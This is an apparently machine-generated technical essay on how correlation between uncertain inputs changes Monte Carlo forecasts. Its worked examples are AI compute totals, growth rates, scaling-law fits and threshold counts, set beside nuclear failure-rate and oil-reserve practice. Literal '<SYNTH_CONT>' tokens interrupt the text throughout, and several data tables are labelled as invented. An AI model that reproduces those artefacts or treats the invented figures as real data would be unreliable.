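A shared error that widens the range for a total can disappear from a comparison. If data centres A and B have the same number of chips and the same unknown utilisation, the ratio of their outputs is exactly 1, because utilisation multiplies both outputs and cancels. If the forecaster draws each centre's utilisation independently, it doesn't cancel, and the 90% interval for the ratio is a factor of about 1.8 either way. The ratio is then more uncertain than either output, because A's utilisation may be overestimated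 while B's is underestimated.

For two log-normal outputs with the same σ, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ at 0.5, the ratio is exactly as uncertain as one site's output, so its 90% interval is a factor of 1.5 either way. With ρ at 0.9, the factor is still about 1.2. JCGM has a more general formula for products and quotients, in which the correlation term has a negative sign for a ratio. It doesn't require log-normal distributions, but it is approximate for most distributions.

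Shares of a total behave like ratios. If the ten data centres all use the same draw, each does exactly 10% of the work. If their draws are independent, the 90% interval for one site's share is about 7% to 14%.

A shared error cancels completely from a difference only when the two units are the same size. Suppose A has 200,000 H100-equivalents and B has 100,000. If both have the same utilisation, U, A does exactly twice as much work as B, but the difference between them is 100,000 × U, so its 90% interval is about 23,000 to 53,000 H100s at full rated speed. If their utilisations are drawn independently, the interval is about 6,000 to 72,000, and B has a 2% chance of doing more work than A.

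An error cancels in a ratio only if it affects the numerator and the denominator in the same way. For example, Denain and Wu divided estimated training costs by research budgets that the companies had disclosed, so errors in the assumed utilisation and chip price affected only the numerator and carried over in full to the resulting share. In a comparison of MiniMax's and Z.ai's training costs using the same simulation, those errors would largely cancel, and the remaining uncertainty would come mainly from the amount of arithmetic that each model required. For the same reason, a comparison between two AI models on the same tasks can be more precise than either model's score.

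A fully shared draw is conservative for a total, because it gives the widest range, but it can produce false certainty in a ranking. If A has 20% more chips than B, a shared utilisation makes A certain to do more work. That probability falls to 77% with ρ at 0.5 and to 70% with independent draws. A forecaster who reports both totals and rankings from one simulation therefore can't make both cautious by choosing either fully shared or independent draws.

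Readers can't calculate the uncertainty of A + B or A ÷ B from the published marginal intervals for A and B alone. JCGM therefore recommends that anyone who reports several results from one measurement also report their covariances or correlations.

### Adding percentiles and medians

Readers who have only the marginal intervals often add the low ends to get a low estimate for the total, and the high ends to get a high estimate. This implicitly assumes that all the parts move together, and is correct only if they do. For the ten data centres, ten times the 5th percentile of a single site is about 233,000, which equals the 5th percentile of the total under a fully shared draw. Under independent draws, the 5th percentile of the total is about 316,000, and the probability of a total below 233,000 is less than one in a million.

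According to PetroWiki's *Aggregation of forecasts*, US securities rules require oil companies to do this addition when they report their reserves, by summing the estimates for their fields in each category. The low estimate, called proved reserves, is often the amount a company has a 90% chance of recovering or exceeding. The industry calls it P90, although most statisticians would call it the 10th percentile. In PetroWiki's example of a company with three independent assets, the P90 of the whole portfolio is well above the sum of the three low estimates.

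The oil industry's classification system also recommends simple sums, but warns that summed proved reserves may be very conservative and summed high estimates very optimistic. SPEE (2021), a society of engineers who evaluate oil reserves, quotes a later version that still advises against combining probability distributions beyond the level of a field, property or project in reported figures. McLane, in *Quantifying Uncertainty Related to Aggregation*, calls the summation "mathematically illegitimate" and says it makes proved reserves increasingly conservative.

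The criticism is strongest when the parts are numerous and independent. In the data centre example with independent draws, the sum of the 5th percentiles is 26% below the true 5th percentile for ten sites and 33% below it for a hundred. The criticism is weaker when the parts share important unknowns. PetroWiki itself treats fields within a cluster development as often dependent, with complex interactions, and reserves simple methods for portfolios whose uncertainties are largely independent. A simple sum is also easy to check, which may matter more to a regulator than a realistic interval. But it should not be labelled a "90% interval for the total" unless the parts move together.

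Adding medians causes a different error when the distributions are skewed. The ten data centres each have a median of 35,000, and these sum to 350,000. That is the median of the total if the data centres fully share one draw, but if their draws are independent, the median is about 360,000. The long upper tails raise it towards the sum of the means, and it gets closer to that sum as the number of independent units grows.

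A 3% error hardly matters, but the error grows quickly as the distributions widen. If each unit's 90% interval ran from a tenth of its median to ten times its median, its mean would be 2.7 times its median, and the median of the total of ten independent units would be about twice the sum of their medians. Such wide intervals are common for quantities that nobody has measured directly.

PetroWiki suggests converting each median to an approximate mean before adding:

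mean ≈ (3 × median + 10th percentile + 90th percentile) ÷ 5

For the utilisation in the example, the formula gives 35.7%. The median is 35% and the true mean is 36.1%, so the formula removes about two thirds of the error from using the median as the mean. It is less accurate for strongly skewed distributions. With a factor of 10 either way, it gives 1.8 times the median, but the true mean is 2.7 times the median. PetroWiki recommends the formula only for moderate skew.

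*Do Not Sum Earned-Value-Based WBS-Element Estimates-at-Completion* (Book, 2000) makes the general argument for the costs of aerospace programmes. Analysts can estimate a programme's final cost from data on the whole programme or by summing estimates for each part, and the two results often disagree. Book recommends treating each estimate as a random quantity and deriving the median and percentiles of the total statistically. A simulation that adds up the outputs within each simulated world does this without extra work.

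### Parts of a fixed total

So far the correlations have been zero or positive. They are negative when the parts have to add up to a known total, because an overestimate of one part then requires an underestimate of another. The formula for the variance of a total shows how negative they are. If the total is fixed, its variance is zero, so 1 + (n − 1)ρ must also be zero, and

ρ = −1 ÷ (n − 1)

This correlation is −1 for two parts and about −0.11 for ten equally uncertain parts. It is the lowest correlation that n quantities can all have with one another, because anything lower would give their total a negative variance.

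For example, suppose a company is known to have bought a million chips of two types. Type A has the rated speed of an H100 and type B is 2.3 times as fast. The share of type B is about 50%, with a 90% interval of 40% to 60%. If B's share is p, the company's capacity in millions of H100-equivalents is

(1 − p) + 2.3p = 1 + 1.3p

This gives 1.65 million H100-equivalents, plus or minus 0.13 million. If the forecaster drew the two shares independently, the interval would be almost twice as wide, at ±0.25 million, and the chips in most simulations would not add up to one million. Adding the low ends of the two types together, and likewise the high ends, would give ±0.33 million. If both types had the same rated speed, uncertainty about the mix would not affect total capacity.

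Negative correlation makes ratios more uncertain. In the same example, the 90% interval for the ratio of type B to type A chips is a factor of 1.5 either way. Independent draws would give a factor of only about 1.3, which is too low because they leave out the constraint that each additional type B chip means one fewer type A chip.

When a total has two parts, a forecaster can draw one share and subtract it from 100% to get the other. With three or more, as when forecasters divide a manufacturer's chip sales among its products, a common method is to draw a positive number for each part and divide it by the sum of all of them. The shares then add up to 100% in every simulated world, but the division changes their intervals. For example, if two shares start with independent intervals of 50% plus or minus 10 percentage points, the division narrows them to about plus or minus 7 points. The forecaster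 therefore has to check the intervals after the division and start with wider ones if necessary. The Dirichlet distribution, designed for shares, avoids the division, but once the average shares are fixed, it has only one setting for the overall uncertainty.

Often the total is also uncertain, which gives the parts a shared error and raises their correlation. If the company's total number of chips had a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way, the numbers of type A and type B chips would have a correlation of about 0.6, even though their shares had a correlation of −1. A forecaster who drew the total once and the shares once in each simulated world would get both effects without specifying a correlation between the two chip counts.

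## Effects on growth rates, products and threshold counts

Compound growth adds up errors over time in much the same way as a total adds them up over data centres, except that the errors add on the logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster expects the compute of the largest AI training run to grow fivefold a year. The natural logarithm of each year's growth factor, g, has a mean of 1.61 (the logarithm of 5) and a standard deviation of 0.2. For a single year, the 90% interval is then 3.6 to 6.9 times, or a factor of 1.39 either way. After T years,

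ln(compute) = ln(compute today) + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

The median after five years is 5⁵, or about 3,100 times today's compute, whatever the forecaster assumes about how the years are related, but the interval depends heavily on that assumption. If growth has a single rate that the forecaster doesn't know, g is the same in every year of a simulated world. The sum is 5g, its standard deviation is 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the 90% interval is a factor of 5.2 either way, from about 600 to 16,000 times today's compute. If the simulation draws a new rate each year, high and low years partly cancel. The standard deviation falls to √5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and the interval is a factor of 2.1 either way, from about 1,500 to 6,500 times today's compute.

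The error on the logarithmic scale grows in proportion to T if the growth rate is fixed, and to √T if it is redrawn each year. The table gives the factor by which the ends of a 90% interval lie above and below the median. The middle column uses the formula for the variance of a total, with years in place of data centres.

| Years ahead | Fixed but unknown rate | Half of the variance shared (ρ = 0.5) | Rate redrawn each year |
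|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 27 | 11 | 2.8 |

All three columns start from the same number, so a forecaster can't choose between them by how well the model fits a single year.

### When each growth model is right

A fixed rate is right when the uncertainty is about the long-run trend itself. For example, two analysts may disagree about whether compute has been growing fourfold or sixfold a year because their datasets include different AI models. One is closer to the truth, and the other's error repeats every year.

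A redrawn rate is right when growth differs from year to year, the differences are unrelated, and their effects on the total are permanent. For example, data centres built in a year of unusually high investment still exist five years later, so they remain in the total. Other fluctuations reverse. If a company finishes a large training run in January instead of December, growth is lower in one year and higher in the next, and the level soon returns to the trend. Such errors don't accumulate, so even the redrawn rate overstates their long-run effect.

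Most forecasts contain both kinds of uncertainty, because forecasters estimate the trend from a few years that fluctuate. Suppose the yearly standard deviation of 0.2 describes real, unrelated differences between years, and the forecaster has estimated the average from n past years. The average has a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √n, which is the same in every future year. The variance of the forecast after T years is

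0.04 × T + 0.04 × T² ÷ n

The left part comes from future fluctuations and the right part from the error in the estimated trend. With eight years of data, the 90% interval for a five-year forecast extends a factor of about 2.6 either way. The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and the error in the trend is larger for longer forecasts.

This calculation assumes that the trend won't change. If the growth rate drifts, so that each year's rate equals the previous year's plus a new change with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error grows faster than with a fixed rate. The first year's interval is a factor of 1.39 in both cases, but the five-year interval is a factor of about 11 with drift. A drifting rate is therefore a more cautious assumption than a fixed unknown rate, even though the fixed rate gives the widest interval in the table.

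### Errors in a scaling exponent

Scaling laws extrapolate over compute instead of time. A simple version is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A sets the size of the removable part, and the scaling exponent α sets how quickly that part falls as C grows.

Suppose the forecaster knows the removable part well at some amount of compute C₀, in the middle of the data. An error in α then changes the forecast for the removable part at C by

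change in ln(removable part) = −(error in α) × ln(C ÷ C₀)

The error grows linearly with the logarithm of the distance, just as it grows linearly with time for a fixed growth rate. If α is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, each tenfold increase in compute beyond C₀ adds about 2.3 percentage points to the uncertainty in the removable part. After six tenfold increases, its standard deviation is about 14%.

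The effect on the loss is smaller, because the removable part shrinks as compute grows. If E is known exactly, the effect of the error in α on L peaks at about 1,000 times C₀ and then declines. The exponent matters much more for estimates of the compute needed to reduce the removable part. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 100 times, with a 90% interval from 64 to 180 times. Cutting it to a quarter takes about 10,000 times as much, with an interval from 4,100 to 32,000 times. A forecaster who reports only the loss may see a narrow interval and wrongly conclude that the exponent hardly matters.

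### Why the parameters belong together

The forecaster has to estimate E, A and α from the same data, so the estimates depend on one another. If E is lower, more of the loss is removable, and that removable loss must fall less steeply to fit the same points. The table compares two sets of values that might be hard to tell apart using only models trained with 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The last row combines E and A from the first set with α from the second.

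| Parameters | Loss at 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 | At 10^22 | At 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1.7, A = 1,000, α = 0.150 | 3.70 | 2.70 | 2.20 | 1.83 |
| E = 1.6, A = 580, α = 0.136 | 3.67 | 2.71 | 2.19 | 1.77 |
| E = 1.7, A = 1,000, α = 0.136 | 5.26 | 3.61 | 2.72 | 1.99 |

Predictions from the two fitted sets differ by less than 1% near the data and by about 3% at 10^26 FLOP. The mixed set misses the data by 24% or more at all three points between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, although each of its values is plausible on its own. A simulation that draws E, A and α from separate intervals often produces such curves, so its interval at 10^26 FLOP contains many forecasts that the data rule out.

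The remedy is again to draw whole sets of fitted parameters from a posterior or a bootstrap. Writing the removable part as R₀ × (C ÷ C₀)^(−α), where R₀ is its value at C₀, a point in the middle of the data, also helps. This removes most of the correlation between slope and height, but E and α remain correlated, so the forecaster still needs the joint fit.

### The Chinchilla replication

A joint fit can still give a badly wrong interval. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted a scaling law, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that separates the effects of a model's size and the amount of its training data. The paper used it to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget. One of its three methods gave a best size proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.46, with an interval for the exponent only 0.001 wide.

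Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published plot and repeated that fit. They obtained an exponent of about 0.51, which agreed with the original team's other two methods. They also calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably ran fewer than 500.

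Over four tenfold increases in compute, an exponent known to within 0.001 would determine the best model size to within about 1%, but the difference between 0.46 and 0.51 changes it by about 60%. Even with perfect sampling, a simulation that used the published interval would have given a narrow but wrong range for every future model, because all the forecasts share the same exponent.

Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond one paper. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) estimated more than a thousand scaling laws from existing models and found that predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models of similar size. It also found considerable variation between models that differ only in their random starting values. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found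 that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. Without the data or the fitted parameter sets, an outside forecaster can't recover the dependence between the parameters and has to guess it.

### Products of the same unknown

In sums, sharing a parameter widens the interval but leaves the mean alone. In products, it also changes the mean. Suppose a safety system has two identical pumps and fails only if both do. Each fails with probability λ. Even if one pump's failure has no influence on the other, the system fails with probability λ², and an engineer who is unsure of λ has to average λ² over its possible values. As Deng notes, this average is larger than the square of the average:

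E[λ²] = E[λ]² + Var(λ)

Here E[ ] stands for the mean. For a log-normal λ with median m, the two sides of the comparison follow from the formula for a log-normal's mean:

1. The mean of λ is m × e^(σ²/2), so its square is m² × e^(σ²).
2. The logarithm of λ² is twice that of λ, so λ² is also log-normal, with median m² and a standard deviation of 2σ on the logarithmic scale.
3. The mean of λ² is therefore m² × e^((2σ)²/2) = m² × e^(2σ²).
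4. Dividing this by the square from step 1 gives

E[λ²] = E[λ]² × e^(σ²)

If the 95th percentile of λ is 3 times its median, σ is 0.67 and the true mean is 1.56 times the mean from independent draws. If it is 10 times the median, σ is 1.40 and the ratio of the means is about 7. The median of the product is m² under both methods, so a forecaster who compares only medians won't notice the error. If the 90% interval of λ extends a factor of 10 above and below its median, the 90% interval of the product extends a factor of 100 above and below its median with a shared draw, and a factor of about 26 with independent draws.

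The effect increases quickly with the number of components. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, give the ratio of the correct mean to the independent answer for n components as

e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2)

when λ is log-normal. They compare this with the gamma distribution, another common choice for failure rates, whose upper tail is thinner. If a is the gamma distribution's shape parameter (lower values mean more uncertainty relative to the mean), the ratio is

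(1 + 1/a) × (1 + 2/a) × … × (1 + (n − 1)/a)

For two components, the ratio depends only on the mean and variance, so gamma and log-normal distributions that match in both give the same ratio. For three or more, Song and Kim report that the log-normal always gives the higher ratio. The table shows how much the two formulas differ when the distributions have the same mean and variance.

| Log-normal's 95th percentile ÷ median | Two components, either distribution | Three components, log-normal | Three components, gamma |
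|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 | 94 |

Forecasters should be suspicious of the result in the bottom row, because half of the mean of λ³ in the log-normal case comes from values of λ more than 357 times the median, which have a probability of about 1 in 75,000. Nobody has evidence about that part of the distribution, and a simulation with 10,000 worlds will usually contain no such value, so its estimate of the mean will be far too low.

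### How nuclear engineers treat the problem

Nuclear engineers run into this problem because they pool the records of similar parts. Song and Kim explain that they do this because the parts seldom fail. The standard reference for the resulting state-of-knowledge correlation is Apostolakis and Kaplan's *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981).

Deng gives each motor-driven pump a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ of failing during a 24-hour mission, and the failure rate follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5. The formula above gives the earlier factor of 3 for two pumps and 3 × 5 = 15 for three. This agrees with Deng's calculated means, in which the probability that all three pumps fail is about 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ with a shared failure rate and 2.7 × 10⁻¹² without one. Emergency diesel generators fail far more often, but engineers know their failure rate more precisely, and the factor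 for two generators is only about 1.5. The effect therefore depends on how uncertain the failure rate is and very little on how high it is.

Physical common causes can matter much more. A maintenance error or a flood may disable both pumps at once, and Deng puts the probability of such a double failure at 9.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 160 times the probability of two separate failures with a shared rate. Drawing one failure rate for both pumps does not represent these events, so the engineers have to model them separately. Similarly, drawing one utilisation for all data centres in an AI forecast does not model a power cut that stops several of them.

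One reactor accident shows where the state-of-knowledge correlation is important. Valves in series separate a reactor's high-pressure cooling water from low-pressure pipes that lead outside the containment building. If the valves fail, water can escape where the building can't hold it. Bozoki and Kohut (1987), in *Interfacing Systems LOCA at PWRs*, model two such valves as a sequence. The first valve fails at random, at rate λ. The second is then exposed to the reactor's pressure and either fails at once, with probability d, or fails later at the same rate λ. Averaged over a period T, the frequency with which both fail is approximately

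λ²T + 2λd

The first term contains the square of a rate that engineers know only from pooled data. If λ is log-normal and its 95th percentile is 10 times its median, the mean of that term is about 7 times what independent draws would give. With a mean λ of one failure per thousand years and T of one year, the term rises from 1 to about 7 in a million per year. The second term needs no correction if the engineers' uncertainty about d is independent of their uncertainty about λ.

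For a whole plant, the effect is usually small. EPRI reports that including the correlation raised the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by less than 10% in several sample models, but warns that the effect can be significant for simultaneous valve ruptures. *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* (Choi, 2018) describes an example plant with 24,083 combinations of failures that could damage the core, 3,641 of which contain correlated failures. Including the correlation raises the total frequency of core damage from 1.093 to 1.103 in a million per year, or about 1%. A hundred simulations of 100,000 iterations each gave means between 1.071 and 1.142 in a million, so a single simulation would not reliably detect the change, which is why Choi calculates the mean exactly.

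Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, attributes the small totals to the many different kinds of failure that contribute to the risk and to plants' increasing use of their own data, which means fewer components share an estimate. EPRI gives figures for pairs of correlated components. If the 95th percentile of the failure rate is 3 times its median and the pairs contribute less than about 18% of the total risk, the correlation raises that total by less than 10%. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the pairs must contribute less than about 2% for the increase to stay below 10%.

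The correlation can also distort an analysis before sampling begins. Engineers discard combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is below a cut-off. Choi warns that if they estimate these frequencies as though the failure rates were unrelated, they may discard combinations that belong in the total. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, therefore expects analysts to include the correlation or justify neglecting it. It is disputed whether similar components have identical failure rates, as a fully shared draw assumes.

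### Products in AI forecasts

An AI forecast often consists entirely of products of one unknown. The most common case is compound growth, in which five years of growth at a fixed rate is the yearly growth factor raised to the fifth power. With σ at 0.2 and n at 5, the log-normal formula gives e^(10 × 0.04), or 1.49, as the ratio of the mean with a fixed unknown rate to the mean with a rate redrawn each year. In the example of fivefold growth, these means are about 5,200 and 3,500 times today's compute after five years, although the medians are equal. After ten years, the ratio is 6. A forecaster who reports expected compute or expected spending therefore has to decide how the years are related, even if the report gives no interval.

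An average success rate per step can understate an AI agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and evaluators think the agent's success rate per step is equally likely to be 90% or 99%. Whichever rate is correct applies to all 50 steps, so the agent has about a 0.5% chance of completing the task if the rate is 90% and a 61% chance if it is 99%. The average of these is about 31%. Using the average rate of 94.5% gives 0.945⁵⁰, or about 6%, because this is equivalent to giving the agent a new, unrelated success rate at each step.

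### Counting models above a threshold

The expected number of AI models that exceed a training compute threshold is the sum of their individual probabilities of exceeding it, so it doesn't depend on how correlated the models are. If ten models each have a 50% chance, the expected number is five, but the correlation does affect the probabilities of particular counts.

Suppose a forecaster knows how many chips trained each of ten models and for how long, but not the chips' utilisation, and that the median estimate of each model's training compute is exactly at the threshold. If all ten models have the same utilisation, there is a 50% chance that all of them exceed the threshold and a 50% chance that none does. If their utilisations are independent, the number that exceed it is distributed like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and the probability that none does is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

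| | Independent draws | ρ = 0.5 | Fully shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability that none passes | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| Probability that three to seven pass | 89% | 45% | 0% |
| Probability that all ten pass | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

When ρ is 0.5, every count from zero to ten is equally likely, with a probability of 1 in 11. The expected count of five describes that distribution poorly, and a count of five can't occur at all if the draw is fully shared.

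The difference also matters for rare events. If each of ten models has a 5% chance of passing, the expected count is 0.5. If the draws are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one model passes, and it will probably be the only one. If the draw is fully shared, there is a 5% chance that all ten pass and a 95% chance that none do. A regulator with staff for two cases a year might prepare very differently for these two forecasts.

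Real models have different chances of passing the threshold. If the only uncertainty is one shared parameter, and a higher value raises every model's compute, the models pass in a fixed order, starting with the one with the highest estimate. The probability that at least one passes is then the highest individual probability, and the probability that all pass is the lowest. For nine models with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the chance that none passes is 10% with a fully shared draw and about 0.04% with independent draws. The expected count is 4.5 in both cases.

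### First-crossing dates

Uncertainty about growth also makes it uncertain when a quantity will reach a threshold. At fivefold growth a year, compute reaches 1,000 times today's level after about 4.3 years. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the 90% interval is 3.6 to 5.4 years from now. If the rate fluctuates independently, the interval is about 3.9 to 4.7 years. The interval for a fixed rate is lopsided because slow growth delays the date by more than equally unlikely fast growth brings it forward.

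When several developers could be the first to cross a threshold, the correlation between their dates affects both the median and the interval for the first crossing. Suppose ten developers' crossing dates are each normally distributed, with a median three years from now and a standard deviation of one year. If the dates depend entirely on one unknown, such as the industry's growth rate, all ten developers cross together and the median for the first crossing is still three years. If the simulation draws the ten dates independently, the median for the earliest is 1.5 years, with a 90% interval from about 0.4 to 2.4 years. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the median is about 1.9 years.

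Independent draws also delay the last crossing, to a median of 4.5 years, which produces a long race between developers. A fully shared draw produces no race because all developers cross on the same day. Adding developers widens the difference, since the median first crossing among a hundred independent draws is only about half a year from now, while the shared date is the same for a hundred developers as for ten.

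An early first crossing is realistic to the extent that developers differ in ways the forecaster can't foresee, such as their budgets or the success of their methods. If the forecaster is mainly unsure about a quantity that has the same value for all developers, the early date comes from sampling that quantity separately for each one, because each extra developer adds another chance of drawing a favourable value.

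The same thing can happen with a single developer if the program redraws a constant over time. Suppose an unknown conversion factor determines whether a system's measured score corresponds to some practical ability, and the system has a 10% chance of being above the threshold for that ability in each of the next eight quarters. If the factor is constant and the score stays the same, the chance of a crossing within the two years is 10%. If the program redraws the factor independently every quarter, the chance of at least one crossing rises to 57%.

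## How much correlation to assume

The examples so far took ρ as given, but in a real forecast somebody has to choose it. One way is to put a number on the earlier check of how far news about one unit should move the estimate for another. Suppose data centres A and B have the same median utilisation and equally wide log-normal distributions, with a common component and unit-specific ones. Once the forecaster knows A's true value, the new median for B is

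median × (true value of A ÷ median)^ρ

If the median is 35% and A turns out to achieve 50%, moving the estimate for B to 42% implies a ρ of 0.5. The forecaster can therefore answer in percentages and calculate ρ afterwards:

ρ = ln(new estimate for B ÷ old estimate) ÷ ln(true value of A ÷ old estimate)

The answer has to reflect what the forecaster already knows. Someone who has good data on the industry's median learns little about B from A, because only the differences between sites are still uncertain. The revealed value also has to be the true one, because an estimate may contain errors of its own and should move the forecaster less. Asking about a surprisingly low value is useful too. If a low value at A would move the estimate for B much further than a high one, a single ρ doesn't describe the dependence well.

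### Four applications

The correlation between utilisation at two laboratories is probably moderate. One laboratory's figure should change the estimate for the other, because the two use similar chips and software and because the forecaster's source may be mistaken. But hardly anyone would cut their estimate for Google by two thirds because of the second-hand figure of 11% for xAI, since much of xAI's problem seems to be specific to xAI. A forecaster who would raise their estimate for the second laboratory from 35% to 40% on hearing that the first achieved 50% is assuming a ρ of about 0.37. Two sites that belong to one laboratory should have a higher ρ, because they share engineers and software.

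For the price of one chip in successive quarters, ρ should be high between neighbouring quarters and lower between distant ones. If buyers paid 20% more than forecast this quarter, they will probably pay nearly 20% more than forecast next quarter, but this quarter's error is a weaker guide to the price in two years. If ρ is 0.9 between neighbouring quarters and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further quarter, it is 0.48 between the first quarter and the eighth. If each quarter's 90% interval is a factor of 1.5 either way, the interval for the eight-quarter average is then a factor of about 1.43, which is much closer to the result for one constant price than to that for independent quarters. If the forecaster has mistaken list prices for the prices buyers pay, the error may not fade at all.

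The correlation to assume between the prices of two chips from one seller depends on why the first price was a surprise. A low price for one chip implies a low price for the other if large buyers get the same discount on everything, but implies almost nothing about it if the seller was clearing old stock. The correlation is negative if a forecaster knows the seller's revenue and the number of chips of each type sold, but not the two prices, because lowering the estimate of one price then requires raising the other.

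The yearly growth rate of compute allows a calculation. In the earlier example, growth varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and the forecaster estimated its average from n past years. Any two future years have the error in that average in common, which gives

ρ = (0.04 ÷ n) ÷ (0.04 + 0.04 ÷ n) = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With eight years of data, the correlation ρ is 0.11. If compute then grows sixfold next year instead of fivefold, the estimate for the year after rises only to about 5.1-fold. Even this small correlation widens the five-year interval from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 2.6. If growth was high only because a company finished a training run early, the estimate for the following year should fall instead.

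### Estimating ρ from data

Šimić, Vuković and Mikuličić (2003), in *Correlation in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Uncertainty Analysis*, list reasons why the uncertainties in a nuclear risk model may be correlated, such as a common data source, similar designs or the same operating environment. They separate the question of how to determine the level of correlation from the question of what it does to the results, and investigate only its effects. Determining the level requires a model of where the errors come from. The usual one is hierarchical:

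log x_i = μ + c + e_i

Here x_i is the true value for unit i, μ is the logarithm of the forecaster's median, c is an error that all units have in common, and e_i is an error that belongs to unit i alone. Both errors average zero and are independent of each other. The correlation between any two units is then

ρ = Var(c) ÷ (Var(c) + Var(e))

This is the same model as the sampling scheme with a common component, written so that a forecaster can estimate its parts from data. The forecaster can estimate Var(e) from the scatter between units. But all the units in one forecast have the same c, so they provide only one observation of it. To estimate Var(c), the forecaster needs several groups of units, each with its own c, such as the same forecast repeated in several years.

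As an invented example, suppose a forecaster predicted 35% utilisation in each of four years, and three laboratories later disclosed their true figures for each year.

| Year | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 | Average (on the logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| 2 | 24% | 28% | 35% | 29% |
| 3 | 38% | 45% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 27% | 38% | 33% | 32% |

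1. Take the natural logarithm of each figure and average the logarithms within each year.
2. Calculate the variance of the laboratories around their year's average. Pooled over the four years, it is 0.025, which estimates Var(e).
3. Calculate the variance of the four yearly averages, which is 0.024. They would differ somewhat even without a common component, because each is an average of only three laboratories. That accounts for 0.025 ÷ 3, or about 0.008.
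4. Subtract this to get an estimate of Var(c), about 0.015.
5. Divide: 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.025) gives a ρ of about 0.38.

Twelve disclosures would be a lot for the AI industry, but the usual 90% interval for ρ in this example still runs from 0 to 0.89. In the earlier example of ten data centres, the uncertainty in the total would be ±13% if ρ were 0 and a factor of 1.47 either way if ρ were 0.89.

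More laboratories per year would help only a little. With a hundred laboratories in each year and the same estimates, the interval would still run from about 0.19 to 0.84, because Var(c) would still be estimated from only four years. Thirty years of data from three laboratories would narrow it to about 0.2 to 0.6, but the industry would have changed greatly by then. The calculation also cannot detect an error that repeats every year. If the forecaster's source always overstated utilisation by the same factor, all four averages would be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

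Forecasters with data from a single year can use a shortcut to estimate ρ, because the range they gave for each unit implies a total variance. A factor of 1.5 either way corresponds to a variance of 0.061. If the scatter between laboratories accounts for 0.025 of that, the rest must be common, and ρ is 1 − 0.025 ÷ 0.061, or about 0.58. The result depends on how accurate the stated range is. And with just three laboratories, the scatter is so uncertain that any ρ from 0 to about 0.84 would be compatible with it.

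### The dispute over pooled failure rates

Nuclear engineers also disagree about how much correlation to assume. Standard guidance is to use the same draw for all components whose failure rates come from the same data. According to NRC guidance, including the resulting correlation is often less work than showing that it doesn't matter.

Wilson and Hunt (2000), in *Problems with correlated data*, object that a shared draw gives an "overly conservative" answer. They call two components correlated if their failure rates come from the same distribution of data, which they distinguish from ordinary statistical correlation. They argue that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic and still overestimates how often the group of components fails.

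The hierarchical model shows what each side has to assume. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the failure probabilities of two pumps with the same log-normal distribution, the mean probability that both fail is

E[λ₁λ₂] = E[λ]² × e^(ρσ²)

Setting ρ to 1 gives the result in the standard guidance, and setting it to 0 gives Wilson and Hunt's result. The table shows the mean as a multiple of the mean with independent draws.

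| 95th percentile ÷ median | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |

Wilson and Hunt are right that one shared draw overstates the risk if the pumps have failure rates of their own. EPRI describes the single draw as the method for a "completely correlated representation". But independent draws understate the risk whenever ρ is above zero. Within this model, they can overstate it only if the distribution for a single pump is too pessimistic or the rates are negatively correlated. Neither is a reason to choose independent draws in general, and an engineer who thinks the data exaggerate the failure rate should correct that rate instead.

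The right ρ depends on what the width of the common distribution represents. Suppose that 10% of the variance is uncertainty about the average of all pumps, 60% is real difference between plants, and 30% is real difference between pumps at the same plant. An engineer who studies one plant doesn't know how its pumps compare with the average, but that unknown is the same for both pumps. So ρ is 0.7 for two pumps at one plant and 0.1 for two pumps at different plants. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the correct mean is 3.9 times the mean calculated under independence in the first case and 1.2 times in the second, even though the engineer used the same distribution for both pairs.

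These shares are also invented, but the argument applies to AI forecasts too. A published range for utilisation across the industry reflects both differences between companies and uncertainty about the average. A forecaster who applies it to ten sites of one company should assume a higher ρ than one who applies it to ten companies.

When nobody knows the correlation ρ, a safety analyst can justify a shared draw as the cautious choice for systems that fail only if all their components fail. Forecasters of AI compute can't justify it the same way, because a shared draw widens the range for a total but narrows the range for a ratio.

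### Shared ignorance and linked failures
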